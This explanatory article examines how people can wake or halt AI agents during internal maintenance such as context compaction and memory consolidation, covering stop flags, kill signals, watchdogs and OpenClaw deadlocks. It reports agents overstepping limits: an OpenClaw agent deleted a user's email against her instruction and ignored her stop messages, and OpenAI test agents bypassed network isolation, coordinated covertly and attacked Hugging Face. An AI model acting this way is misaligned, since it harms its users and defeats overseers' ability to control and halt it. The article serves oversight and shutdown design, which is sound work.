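# Interrupting an AI System During Its Internal Maintenance

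## What is internal maintenance, and why does an AI system stop responding during it?

Internal maintenance is work that an AI system does on its own context, memory, weights or software rather than on a user's task. Systems built on language models need a lot of it when they run for hours or weeks, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and its trained parameters don't change during ordinary use. Some systems stop interacting with the outside world during this work, which raises the question of how people can still reach them, either to put them back to work or to shut them down.

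Suppose an agent (a language model that can run programs and edit files as well as write text) is tidying a company's shared folders. The record of its work nearly fills the model's input limit, so the software starts to replace the older part with a summary. The owner then notices that the agent has been deleting the wrong folder and types "stop". Some products refuse the message until the summary is ready and others queue it, so the model reads it only after the summarising ends. The agent deletes nothing while it is summarising, but a script it started earlier may still be deleting files.

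The owner's message is an attempted interrupt, a signal meant to make a system leave what it is doing before it finishes. An interrupt that suspends maintenance and returns the system to outside work is a wake. One that ends the system's activity is a halt, which is what the owner wants here. The override lets an authorised person or device wake or halt the system during maintenance through a high-priority route. In the example, either no override exists or the owner doesn't know about it, so the owner sent "stop" in-band, through the same queue or program as ordinary messages. An out-of-band command doesn't depend on that queue or program; a crude example is cutting the server's power.

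A language model interacts with everything else through a harness, the ordinary software that passes it messages, runs its tools, and starts or stops its work. The model processes only the text the harness gives it, so a message cannot affect what the model does until the harness delivers it.

### Context compaction

A model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its context window is the largest number it can process at once. Context compaction replaces a long conversation or task history with a shorter summary that fits in the window.

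*Context compaction*, a help page from the AI agent platform Dust, describes the procedure from the user's side. A dial shows how full the context is. At 33% Dust offers a button that starts compaction, at 70% it shows a warning, and at 80% it stops accepting messages until the user compacts the conversation. A model then reads the earlier part of the conversation and summarizes it. After that, Dust sends the model only the summary and any later messages. The older messages stay in storage, visible to the user, and if compaction fails, the conversation continues with its full history. Dust says compaction usually takes between ten seconds and a minute, and it blocks new messages during that time.

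OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, follows a similar routine. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the program summarises the older turns, leaves recent messages intact and keeps the whole history on disk. It handles an early message differently from Dust. OpenClaw normally inserts a message that arrives mid-run into the run itself, which the developers call steering. But when it drives Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a compaction that the user has requested rejects steering. OpenClaw's *queue steering* explains that the message then waits in a queue if the settings allow it, and a "stop" typed at that point would wait there too.

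### Reorganising a memory store

An agent's memory store is a collection of notes kept outside the model, which the harness can copy into later conversations. Notes pile up, repeat each other and go out of date. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes one job for tidying them in detail. Anthropic offers a related service through an interface named Dreams. By default, OpenClaw's job starts at 3 a.m. every day. It reads recent notes and conversation transcripts, removes duplicates, lists candidates for long-term memory and looks for recurring themes. It then scores each candidate on six weighted signals, with the most weight on relevance (0.30) and frequency (0.24). Candidates that pass go to a model without tools, which can only decide what to add, merge or replace. OpenClaw's own code saves the old version of MEMORY.md, the file of long-term notes, before composing the new one. It rejects any rewrite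 that would drop more than a quarter of the earlier entries.

OpenClaw gives no typical running time for the job. One step, writing a short diary entry about the night's work, has a default limit of 48 hours, but that limit applies to any agent run and is not evidence that the step takes nearly that long. The job runs at background priority in its own fresh contexts, separate from the user's conversation, so the agent has no evident reason to stop answering while the job runs.

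### Computing ahead between sessions

An AI system can also use idle time to prepare for the next request. Lin and colleagues proposed this in 2025 and called it sleep-time compute. According to *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026), the model generates questions that a user is likely to ask and computes in advance the quantities needed to answer them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as summarising past context for the next session, and notes that the computation is used to process the context, not to train the model.

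The system reads stored documents or earlier conversation and writes notes for a later prompt, without changing its weights. This can last as long as the gap between sessions, or as long as the operator is willing to pay for it. Usually no user is waiting. If one returns early, the harness could in principle start the session with the notes written so far, since an incomplete set of guesses about future questions is still usable. Some frameworks instead give the job to a second, cheaper model, which runs after every few messages and edits notes that both models share while the first keeps talking to the user.

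### Consolidating experience into weights

Consolidation means reworking recent experience into longer-lasting memory or into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This usually happens while the system isn't serving users. OpenClaw's nightly job is a mild form because it changes only text files, while the more ambitious form changes the weights.

The idea of alternating a learning system between online and offline phases is older than the language-model work. *SIESTA* (Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, 2023) described it for an image classifier. While awake, the classifier answers queries, stores compressed examples and makes adjustments to its last layer that take little compute. While asleep, it replays stored examples and retrains more of the network, up to a fixed number of updates. Harun and colleagues had phones and headsets in mind, which could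 run the sleep phase while charging or while their owners slept.

In 2026 two groups applied the analogy to language models. Their methods have little in common, but their papers at first shared the title *Language Models Need Sleep*. Behrouz and colleagues had posted a version under that title in September 2025. Lee and colleagues chose the title independently and changed theirs when they learned of the overlap, though the ICML conference page still lists their abstract under the old title.

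Lee and colleagues start from the way a model remembers the text in front of it. A standard transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a record of every token in its window, the key-value cache, which grows as the text grows. Hybrid models add blocks with a memory of fixed size, the so-called fast weights. In simplified form each new token changes that memory as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

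Here $S$ is the memory matrix, and $v_t$ and $k_t$ are vectors that the model computes from the token. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory is kept, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the new token is written to memory. When the window is full, the model goes to sleep. It passes over the same text $N$ times, updating $S$ on each pass, then clears the cache and continues. With $N = 1$ it is an ordinary hybrid model. The model receives no outside tokens during the sleep.

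Lee and colleagues tested whether the extra passes help a model answer questions about text it can no longer look up. In one task, the model read four strings of 24 binary digits, losing each from the cache before it saw the next. It then had to give the first digit of each string after 32 steps of Rule 110, a simple rule for rewriting such strings. Without sleep, it got all the answers right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Two passes raised this to roughly 20%, and three or four to above 30%. In a second task, Depo, the model had to follow a chain of links through a scrambled list, and only the version with four passes began to make progress on chains of 16 links. The third test, GSM-Infinite, used generated arithmetic word problems too long for the model's window. On problems with eight operations, six passes raised the accuracy of Jet-Nemotron (two billion parameters) from 35.1%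 to 38.8%, and four passes raised that of Ouro (1.4 billion) from 21.0% to 27.2%.

These are real but modest gains on small models. The weights written during sleep are also less permanent than weights usually are, because in the published training procedure the matrix $S$ starts from zero for every new sequence. This kind of maintenance is therefore closer to very thorough compaction than to permanent learning.

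Behrouz and colleagues do aim at lasting change. Their model contains blocks of parameters that update at different speeds, and sleep moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one before the next update of the fast block can overwrite it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The system computes the coming update of the fast block but does not yet apply it.
2. It adds a small set of new parameters to the slower block and trains only those, so that the enlarged and updated model reproduces the behaviour of the model as it was before.
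3. It applies the update, switches on the new parameters and clears the temporary ones that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

In the second stage, "dreaming", the model generates synthetic training texts, and the system keeps the most promising ones plus a few chosen at random. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each kept text and rewards the model for generating the texts that improved their copies.

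The tests covered text classification, long documents, translation, mathematics and the absorption of new facts. For the last, a model had to answer questions about a passage without access to it. The unmodified model scored 31.9%, plain fine-tuning 33.4%, an earlier self-training method called SEAL 46.7%, and the full sleep procedure 48.9%. Without dreaming the score fell to 35.7%, so most of the gain came from the dreams. Consolidation alone did better on other tasks. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, it raised the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 76.6% for the best rival method. A model that learned two unfamiliar languages in sequence did nearly as well on each as if it had learned that language alone. The 80% success rate on abstract puzzles, compared with SEAL's 72.5%, deserves less weight because it is based on eight held-out tasks.

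Both groups measured what a model could do after sleeping, and no user tried to reach it while it slept. Neither paper's main text gives the length of a sleep in seconds or minutes. Lee and colleagues use "sleep duration" to mean the number of passes.

A follow-up paper, *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to ordinary transformers, where the extra passes refine the key-value cache and the model keeps its full context. The 1.2-billion-parameter model slept after every 256 tokens, which caused regular spikes in response time. With a very long text already in the window, the sleeps added 2.6% to the total time for writing an answer at two passes and 7.6% at four. If the added time was spread evenly, each four-pass sleep took about as long as writing twenty tokens, which is too short to need an emergency override. The procedure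 of Behrouz and colleagues must take far longer, since it involves generating data, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning many copies, but the exact time depends on the model and hardware.

### Why the system goes quiet

From the user's chair, a system that has shut its doors looks much like one that is merely busy, or one that has crashed.

Sometimes designers shut out input on purpose, as with Dust's block on new messages and sleep in both of the papers above. There can be a good technical reason for this, and the clearest demonstration comes from outside AI. *Why do continual physical learners need sleep?* (Elmeligy, Pashine and Schwarz, 2026) simulates a network of springs that learns mechanical tasks by adjusting its own stiffness. The more tasks the network learns, the harder it becomes to teach it new ones, but a repair process can restore the lost capacity. During the repair, each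 spring estimates how much load it carries from its own random jiggling. If a task pulls on the network at the same time, the pull adds to the jiggling and the estimate comes out too high. The repair then weakens exactly the springs that the task is using.

Even in this case, total isolation was unnecessary. The error can only raise the estimate, so a spring that looks underused during a task really is underused, and the network can strengthen it immediately. Only weakening has to wait for the quiet phase. A spring network is too different from a language model to provide a design rule, but the result suggests checking which parts of a maintenance job require isolation before isolating the system for the whole job.

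In other cases the system would accept the message, but the message has to wait because the maintenance is using something it also needs, such as a processor, a file or a place in a queue. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes agent software that puts a compaction request into the same run loop that handles the model's turns, and carries it out between turns so as not to corrupt one in progress. To protect the data, OpenClaw locks the transcript file while one process changes it. By default other processes wait up to 60 seconds for the lock, and no process may hold it for more than five minutes.

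One user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment, ran into this kind of wait outside maintenance. The post *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution* describes typing a request to stop while the agent was running a command. The interface rejected the request because the previous input was still unprocessed. This is a single complaint, but it shows the weakness of an in-band stop, which goes through the same channel as other input and can therefore be delayed by the work it is meant to end.

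The last possibility is that the process has hung. This happens during maintenance too. BinHPdev and gumadeiras added a time limit to OpenClaw's compaction so that a stalled run would release the sessions it was blocking.

These causes need different remedies. A separate queue for urgent messages helps when the ordinary queue is full, but not when the process has hung. If the designers chose to block messages during maintenance, someone has to decide which ones to let through.

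### Maintenance beside a working agent

A lot of current maintenance runs as a separate job while the agent keeps answering. The second model that edits shared notes works this way, and OpenClaw's nightly job can too. How far this could extend to the other cases is partly a matter of inference, but it looks more likely to require extra resources than to be impossible.

It is relatively easy to keep an agent responding during compaction. Both Dust and OpenClaw keep the original messages, so a harness could let the agent continue from the old history while another call to the model prepares the summary, then replace that history with the summary when it is ready. Compaction would have to start before the window is full, to leave room for new messages. Dust allows it to start when the window is a third full, which leaves plenty of room.

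Responding to users while changing weights is harder, but in the first step of Behrouz and colleagues' procedure, the system works out the update without changing the running model. In principle, the old version could serve users until the new one is ready. This would require enough memory and processing power for two versions, and a way to carry over whatever the old version learned in the meantime. A phone may not have the capacity, and a data centre's operator would have to decide whether to pay for it.

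The pause is hardest to avoid with the sleep described in the two Lee papers, because the next token depends on the state that the sleep is rewriting. Lee and colleagues suggest running sleeps when the model would be idle anyway, such as while it waits for a tool or for the user to type, but they leave the scheduling to future work.

All of this concerns a system that should answer during maintenance. If the system only has to stop, the model does not need to read or understand the word "stop", because the harness starts and ends the model's work and can end it in the middle of a pass.

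## Why should people be able to wake or halt a system in the middle of maintenance?

People may need to wake a system during maintenance because an outside emergency needs its attention, or halt it because the maintenance is going wrong. They may also need to step in because tools, scheduled jobs and other agents that the system started earlier are still active. In that case, halting the system isn't enough. Someone also has to recall the work, which means cancelling or undoing what the system started.

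### An emergency outside

Some agents already do work that can't wait long. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes a cybersecurity system whose agents investigate alerts as they come in. The agents query databases of known threats, look for unusual behaviour and decide which alerts to pass to a person. According to Avinash Vootkuri, the data scientist who built the system, a mistake can shut out paying customers or let an attacker into the network. Suppose that such an agent also spent two hours each night consolidating what it had learned, during which it could not examine alerts. Unless a second copy of the agent or a human analyst was on duty, no one would investigate an intrusion until the agent had finished.

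The length of the wait depends on when the intrusion begins. If it is equally likely to begin at any moment $t$ of a job that lasts $T$ minutes, and the agent responds only when the job ends, the average wait is

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt = \frac{T}{2}$$

If an intrusion starts at a random point in a two-hour maintenance job and the agent can't respond until the job ends, the average wait is 60 minutes, and one intrusion in four goes unanswered for more than 90 minutes. If an override could have the agent ready to work 35 seconds after the signal is sent (a figure invented for illustration), waking it would take about a hundredth of that average wait.

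These averages cover only emergencies that arise during maintenance. With one two-hour job a day, eleven out of twelve emergencies happen outside it, so the average delay over all emergencies is five minutes. But a company whose intruder arrives five minutes after the job starts would still have to wait almost two hours if nobody could interrupt it.

An override also can't make up for people being slow to use it. According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If half an hour passes before anyone sends the interrupt, the average time from the start of the emergency to the agent's response is about 64 minutes without the override and just over 30 with it. The override then roughly halves the delay instead of dividing it by a hundred. An automatic trigger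 could eliminate most of the remaining half hour, but it would cause some false alarms.

### What the delay costs

The value of the override depends on how harm grows while the system is unavailable. If harm builds up at a steady rate, shortening the delay reduces the total harm proportionally. At 100 dollars a minute, waiting for the job to end costs 6,000 dollars on average, and the 35-second override cuts that to about 58 dollars.

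When harm grows slowly, waiting may be the better choice. Suppose a server disk will fill up in three days and the maintenance takes two hours. Waiting for it to finish does almost no harm, whereas waking the system may mean repeating work. An emergency at a random moment comes, on average, halfway through the job, so if the system has saved nothing, waking it loses an average of one hour of computing.

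When harm compounds, people who plan for the average delay will badly underestimate the average damage. Suppose a virus starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes. After 35 seconds, about one machine is infected, and after an hour, 64 are. But the average number infected by the end of the wait, across all the times the virus could have arrived, is about 490, because the longest waits end with around 4,000.

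Some harm happens too quickly for an override to prevent. An agent can send a bank transfer in a second, so an override that takes 35 seconds is too late to stop it, just as one that takes an hour would be. Preventing the transfer requires a safeguard already in place, such as a rule that the agent cannot send money without approval. An override may still prevent a second transfer, or leave enough time to cancel the first if the bank hasn't processed it.

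If the system is isolated from everything it could damage, halting it late harms nobody, though it may waste some computing. Waking it late can still cause harm. If the company's network is attacked while the security agent is consolidating its memory, even perfect isolation of the agent does nothing to protect the network.

### Maintenance that goes wrong

Maintenance changes what a system will do later, so a mistake can cause damage well after the maintenance ends. A summary may omit an instruction, or training may teach a model something false. Automatic checks catch only some of these mistakes. OpenClaw, for example, limits how many old notes a rewrite may drop, but that limit wouldn't catch the loss of a single note, such as "ask before deleting anything".

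Sometimes people need to halt maintenance because it should never have started. OpenClaw's February 2026 release notes mention a badly formatted setting that made one model provider reject requests, causing loops of errors and "misleading compaction retries." An owner who noticed such a loop would want to stop it, if only to save money.

A halt has a stricter deadline than a wake. Many maintenance jobs, including Dust's compaction, put their result into use only at the end. An operator who spots a fault before then can discard the result and lose only the work done so far. If the halt can't take effect until the job ends, the faulty summary or badly trained weights may already be in use by then.

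### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

The best-known case of an owner blaming maintenance for an agent's behaviour is from February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to her posts, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she had told the agent to look at her inbox and propose which messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

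On the real inbox, the agent started deleting mail without asking. Yue's screenshot shows it running one command after another and writing itself notes such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the deletions continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that nothing had worked until she "killed all the processes on the host".

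Accounts differ on how much mail she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. Çıtak's *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026) puts the number above 200. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), labeled "AI generated", gives it as "hundreds". The agent also wrote "hundreds" in its apology, but included both trashed and archived messages. Yue's widely quoted posts give no figure.

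The agent acted against an instruction, and then it didn't stop when its owner told it to. These two failures probably had different causes.

Yue blamed compaction for the first. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. This is plausible because, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out, Yue had given her order in the chat, which compaction condenses. But nobody has independently confirmed it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue said she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. She added that she might have missed one, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval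 Feel Fragile*, from the unofficial site CoClaw, says the public record lacks the session logs, a full transcript of the prompts and a post-mortem from the developers.

The agent's later answer neither confirms nor refutes Yue's explanation that compaction removed the instruction not to act without approval. When she asked whether it remembered that instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just restated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer either way.

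The stop may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that the harness did not recognize Yue's messages as stop commands. OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness previously recognized only "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt", and only when one of these was the whole message. None of Yue's messages matched, so the harness would have treated them as ordinary conversation. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, ordinary messages sent during a run by default only steer it at the next break between model calls, so whether the run then stops depends on the model.

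The code change added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. Version 2026.2.24, which came out within days of Yue's post, also added "do not do that". Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue the program would have recognised a plain "stop". If so, typing only that word might have saved some of her mail. This is also an inference, since Yue didn't say in her posts which version she was running or how she had configured it.

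The case is limited evidence about interrupting maintenance, because Yue sent her messages while the agent was running commands, apparently after the compaction that she blamed. There is no sign that compaction blocked them. If her explanation is right, the case does show how a fault in maintenance can go unnoticed until the system resumes work. By then the owner needs to halt ordinary work quickly, because this kind of harm builds up over minutes, and a stop that worked at 6:01 would have saved everything the agent deleted afterwards.

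The remedies also differ. According to Tom's Hardware, a rule written in the long-term notes in MEMORY.md survives compaction. Putting the instruction there could have prevented the deletions, but it would not have made the stop messages work. A longer list of stop phrases could have made those messages work, but only after the deletions had started.

### Work that the system started earlier

Killing every process on the computer was crude, but a stop command may end only the agent's current run and leave other things going. OpenClaw agents can start sub-agents, which are separate agent runs in the background. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* lists defaults of up to five active sub-agents per session and no time limit. Sending "/stop" in the chat that launched them ends them too, along with any sub-agents they started. Programs that the agent has started in the background need a separate command,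 and OpenClaw instructs users to ask the agent to kill them. That won't help if the agent is in the middle of compaction and isn't reading its messages. The owner would then have to end the program directly on the computer, as Yue did.

Stop commands work differently in other products. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, "/stop" in the company's Hermes agent kills all running background processes. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Ctrl+C cancels the text that the model is generating. To kill background sub-agents, the user has to press a different key combination twice within three seconds, according to the Claude Code documentation. Someone who has learned what "stop" does in one of these products could easily be wrong about what it does in another.

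Maintenance can make it harder to stop work already under way. If compaction leaves out the fact that the agent started a script an hour ago, the agent's context may no longer show that there is anything to stop. The harness therefore needs its own record of what is running. OpenClaw keeps one for sub-agents, which the owner can list and kill individually. Before resetting a session, OpenClaw also aborts the active runs and clears the queued work. If a run doesn't stop in time, it reports the session as unavailable.

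Restarting the machine may not stop the work. After a restart, OpenClaw can revive sub-agents that were cut off by sending each one a message to resume. It stops doing so only if the same sub-agent needs reviving repeatedly within a short time. Scheduled tasks can also return. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that Cowork, its general-purpose agent, skips a task that comes due while the computer is asleep, then runs it automatically once the computer wakes, so a user who shuts the laptop to prevent a harmful task only delays it.

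Some work passes to other systems. The Gulf News piece gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is still pending and whether anyone can stop it. The same piece cites guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026. According to this guidance, emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough.

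### Can a system that only works on itself harm anyone?

It is tempting to reply that a system busy summarising its own notes can't hurt anybody, so a halt can wait until it has finished. For the model's own computation this is often right: neither the sleeping model of Lee and colleagues nor the one that edits OpenClaw's long-term memory can act on anything outside. But the model is just one part of the system, and a halt can safely wait only if the following conditions hold for all of it:

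1. The system cannot use tools, accounts or a network connection during the job.
2. Nothing that it started earlier is still running, due to start or waiting in another system's queue.
3. The result stays out of use until someone has checked it, and the old version remains available.
4. The job doesn't tie up files, processors or money that other people need.

Even a system that meets all four may have to be woken if people depend on it for a prompt response.

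Nobody appears to have published a count of how many deployed systems meet these conditions, but the defaults of one popular program, OpenClaw, suggest that many don't. By default, OpenClaw runs the main session's tools directly on the owner's computer instead of in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted access. Its sub-agents have no time limit, and its memory job runs at night, when the owner is unlikely to be checking the result. Owners can change all of these settings, so the defaults don't show how people run the program, but a system left on its defaults probably won't meet the conditions.

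Isolation that an operator has deliberately set up can fail too. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an incident during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents were working on test tasks, not maintaining themselves, and OpenAI says they had reduced safeguards. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate the risk during compaction or consolidation, but it is a reason not to assume that isolation will hold.

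An operator who wants to delay halts until maintenance ends could do part of the checking before it begins, by ending background programs, suspending scheduled tasks and confirming that no payment or other instruction is still pending elsewhere. These steps would take longer than a ten-second compaction in the middle of a conversation, so in that case an immediate halt is more practical.

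## How does an interrupt reach a system that is not reading its messages?

An immediate halt has to work even when the model is not reading messages and the harness may be busy or stuck. Programmers have two basic ways to do this. The running program can check at intervals whether someone has asked it to stop, or a lower layer of the system can take control away from it.

### Checking a stop flag

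A stop flag is a value, in memory or in a file, that another program can change. The working program checks it at points its programmer chose. If the flag is set, the program saves what it needs and exits. A job that retrains a model could check the flag after every batch of examples, and a harness that receives a summary word by word could check it after every word.

If the program checks for requests after each 20-second batch, a request that comes at a random moment waits 10 seconds on average and 20 at most. Reading a flag takes a tiny fraction of a second, so saving time is rarely the reason for checking infrequently. More often, the reason is that the program can exit cleanly only at certain points, such as after it has finished writing a file.

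All this depends on the program reaching its next check. A harness that does nothing else while it waits for a model provider to return a summary will never read the flag if the reply never comes. Slow work delays the check. OpenClaw's steering messages, for example, take effect at the next break between model calls, so one long call delays every message sent during it.

### Taking control away

A hardware interrupt doesn't need the running program to check for it. When a network card, a keyboard or a timer sends an interrupt signal, the processor finishes its current instruction, saves its place in the running program and jumps to a separate routine called a handler. Operating systems rely on a timer that interrupts the processor many times a second, so they can regularly take the processor away from a program, even one stuck in an endless loop.

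An interrupt at the wrong moment can do damage, though. If it arrives while the operating system is updating a list that the handler also uses, the handler may read a half-changed list. Processors therefore have an instruction for masking interrupts, which means ignoring them for a while. The signal stays pending, and the processor responds once the masking ends. Programmers try to keep masked stretches very short because everything else has to wait. If a bug leaves the mask on, the machine stops responding to its keyboard, network and timer.

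For such cases many processors have a non-maskable interrupt, which the masking instruction doesn't affect. Hardware makers use it to report serious faults such as memory errors. Some servers have a button that triggers it, so that a technician can make a frozen operating system save the contents of its memory for diagnosis. But a processor that is already handling one non-maskable interrupt usually holds back the next, and the software that handles the interrupt can contain bugs.

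Unix-like operating systems make a similar distinction in software. A program can respond to a termination signal by cleaning up before it exits, or it can ignore the signal. It can't catch or ignore a kill signal, because the operating system ends the program without running any more of its code. The main exception is a program waiting inside the operating system itself, for example on a faulty disk, which may survive until that wait ends.

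Dust's block on new messages during compaction is a kind of masking, except that Dust refuses the messages instead of holding them. The analogy suggests a way to build an override. Maintenance code could hold back ordinary messages, and perhaps some wakes, during a short step that mustn't be interrupted, but a halt would go to the operating system, which can end the process regardless of what the maintenance code blocks. The designer still has to decide what happens to half-finished work when the process ends abruptly, and checkpoints can help with this.

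### Watchdogs

Both methods assume that somebody sends a signal. A watchdog can act when nobody has noticed the fault, because it is a separate timer that acts unless the system resets it in time. In a typical hardware version, a counter runs down from, say, ten seconds, and a working program sets it back to ten every few seconds. If the program hangs, the counter reaches zero and the circuit restarts the machine.

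Dust's compaction usually lasts between ten seconds and a minute, so a watchdog with a 30-second limit that is reset only when compaction finishes would kill many healthy compactions. A ten-minute limit would avoid this but leave a hung session unresponsive for ten minutes. Resetting the timer after each piece of real progress, such as each part of the summary received, allows a shorter limit. If a background routine instead resets the timer every second, the watchdog won't fire even when the compaction hangs.

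A watchdog can't replace the override, because it only detects when the system has stopped making progress. A two-hour consolidation job that is running normally will keep resetting the watchdog's timer, even while an intruder is moving through the company's network.

### The OpenClaw compaction deadlock

CoClaw's *Compaction deadlock*, a community troubleshooting note last reviewed in March 2026, describes an OpenClaw fault in which compaction blocks the commands that would fix the problem. The gateway, the process that connects chat services to the agent, is running and reconnects to them normally, but the user sees a typing indicator for a while, then nothing. In the logs, compaction starts, reaches a time limit of 300 or 600 seconds, and starts again, often each time a new message arrives.

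This happens because OpenClaw handles each session's work in a single lane. While compaction occupies the lane, ordinary messages wait behind it, along with the commands for starting afresh ("/new" and "/reset") and the reset option on the command line. A reset would discard the long history that keeps triggering compaction, but it can't run until compaction leaves the lane. If every message ahead of it set off its own ten-minute compaction attempt, a reset behind six messages would wait an hour. If compaction kept retrying, the wait would have no upper limit.

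CoClaw tells the owner to bypass the message channel by logging in to the machine that runs the gateway and stopping the gateway there, by force if the normal stop command doesn't work quickly. The owner then backs up the session files and chooses between two repairs. Moving the whole folder aside is faster and more reliable, but it resets every session the agent has. The narrower repair is to rename the stuck session's transcript and delete its entry from the index. The owner then restarts the gateway and immediately sends "/new".

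Killing the gateway works because the operating system doesn't go through OpenClaw's queue. But it interrupts every session the gateway serves, including those that were working normally. It also requires access to the host machine, so someone with only a phone and a chat app can't do it.

OpenClaw's developers have changed the code several times to prevent such deadlocks. BinHPdev and gumadeiras added the time limit that frees the lane. A related fix by mverrilli and gumadeiras, *fix(agent): prevent session lock deadlock on timeout during compaction*, addresses sessions that stayed locked after compaction timed out.

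Releasing the lane doesn't necessarily end the work that was blocking it. When a time limit expires, the code waiting for the summary can stop waiting and let new messages through, but the abandoned request may still be running and costing money. If nothing prevents it, its summary could arrive late and overwrite part of the newer conversation. A harness that unlocks a session by removing the stuck run from its list of active runs has the same weakness, since the run may continue.

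A later change suggests that this distinction mattered in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Merge remote-tracking branch 'origin/main' into fix/local-gateway-probe-device-identity* lists the change, which also aborts the underlying compaction on a timeout or cancellation, so that compacting large sessions no longer freezes a run. The same change extends the run's deadline once if compaction is in progress. Adding the abort would have been unnecessary if the earlier time limit had always ended the work, though the developers don't state this in the entry.

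Even a lane that has been freed can fill up again. According to *Compaction timeout*, a third-party troubleshooting note, OpenClaw could respond to a failed compaction by returning to a saved history that was already too long, for example 234,000 tokens for a window of 200,000. The next model call then hung or failed repeatedly, and later messages piled up behind it. One workaround in the note is a script outside OpenClaw that runs every five minutes and archives or removes sessions using more than 90% of their window. The script works like a watchdog, but it responds to the size of the session instead of a missed reset. A restart alone may not help, because a system that reloads the same oversized history will try to compact it again. The note is weak evidence for how often this failure happened.

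### Where a halt can act

Killing the gateway halts the agent at the host machine. The agent can also be halted at other points, from the model itself to the accounts the agent uses, but halting it at any one point leaves something running. In the table below, "inference service" means the servers that run the model and return its output, which for many agents belong to another company.

| Place | What a halt there stops | What may keep running |
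|---|---|---|
| Model | Whatever the model would have done next, if it reads the command and obeys | Scripts, sub-agents and scheduled tasks that the model doesn't end |
| Harness | Further model calls and tool use in the session | Programs already started, and sometimes the current call at the model provider |
| Inference service | New model output for the job | The job's own code, and any tools it has already started |
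| Host machine | All processes on that machine | Work on other machines, and tasks that start again after a restart |
| Network | Traffic over the connection that has been cut | Everything that needs only the local machine |
| Credentials | New access to the accounts they protect | The model, local programs and access granted earlier |

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent into an account. (Access tokens are temporary passes, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes.) Okta, a company that manages logins, has a kill switch for AI agents that acts on their credentials. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its access tokens, after which the agent can't get new tokens. Okta says the switch is manual, and that policy violations and unusual behaviour don't trigger it automatically.

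Existing access tokens can be a problem with any system of this kind. Many services accept a token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If tokens last an hour, an agent that obtained one a minute before the shutdown could use it for another 59 minutes. Losing credentials may also have little effect on internal maintenance. A job that rewrites local notes with a local model needs no account, though one that sends its text to a provider will fail as soon as the provider rejects its key.

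Where the model runs also determines what happens when someone cuts the network. If it runs at a provider, the harness can't reach it and maintenance stops. If it runs on the owner's own machine, consolidation can continue, though it can't harm anyone outside. The owner may also lose the remote connection for sending further commands, so it is worth checking beforehand that the out-of-band route doesn't run over the same cable.

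OpenAI sets up some of these barriers before a job starts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists sandboxes as the company's way of containing models during research. OpenAI has also isolated the training of its most advanced models from the internet, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. A barrier already in place has no interrupt latency, but it can't end a job that is going wrong inside it.

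Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that people shouldn't take for granted even what looks like the most dependable halt, turning off the hardware. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* quotes him as saying that software safety work "assumes that you can pull the plug on the hardware". He said he wasn't claiming that people couldn't pull the plug, but he wanted real-time kill switches built into AI clusters. He also expected future agents to stay active in the background when no one was using them, which is when much internal maintenance takes place.

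Most of these places are useful only for halting a system. To wake one, the harness has to suspend the maintenance, restore a usable context and give the model the urgent message. An override that has to both halt and wake a system could therefore try the harness first and go to the host machine if the harness doesn't confirm within a few seconds. CoClaw's recovery procedure similarly tries the gateway's normal stop command before using force.

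### OpenAI's Control Room

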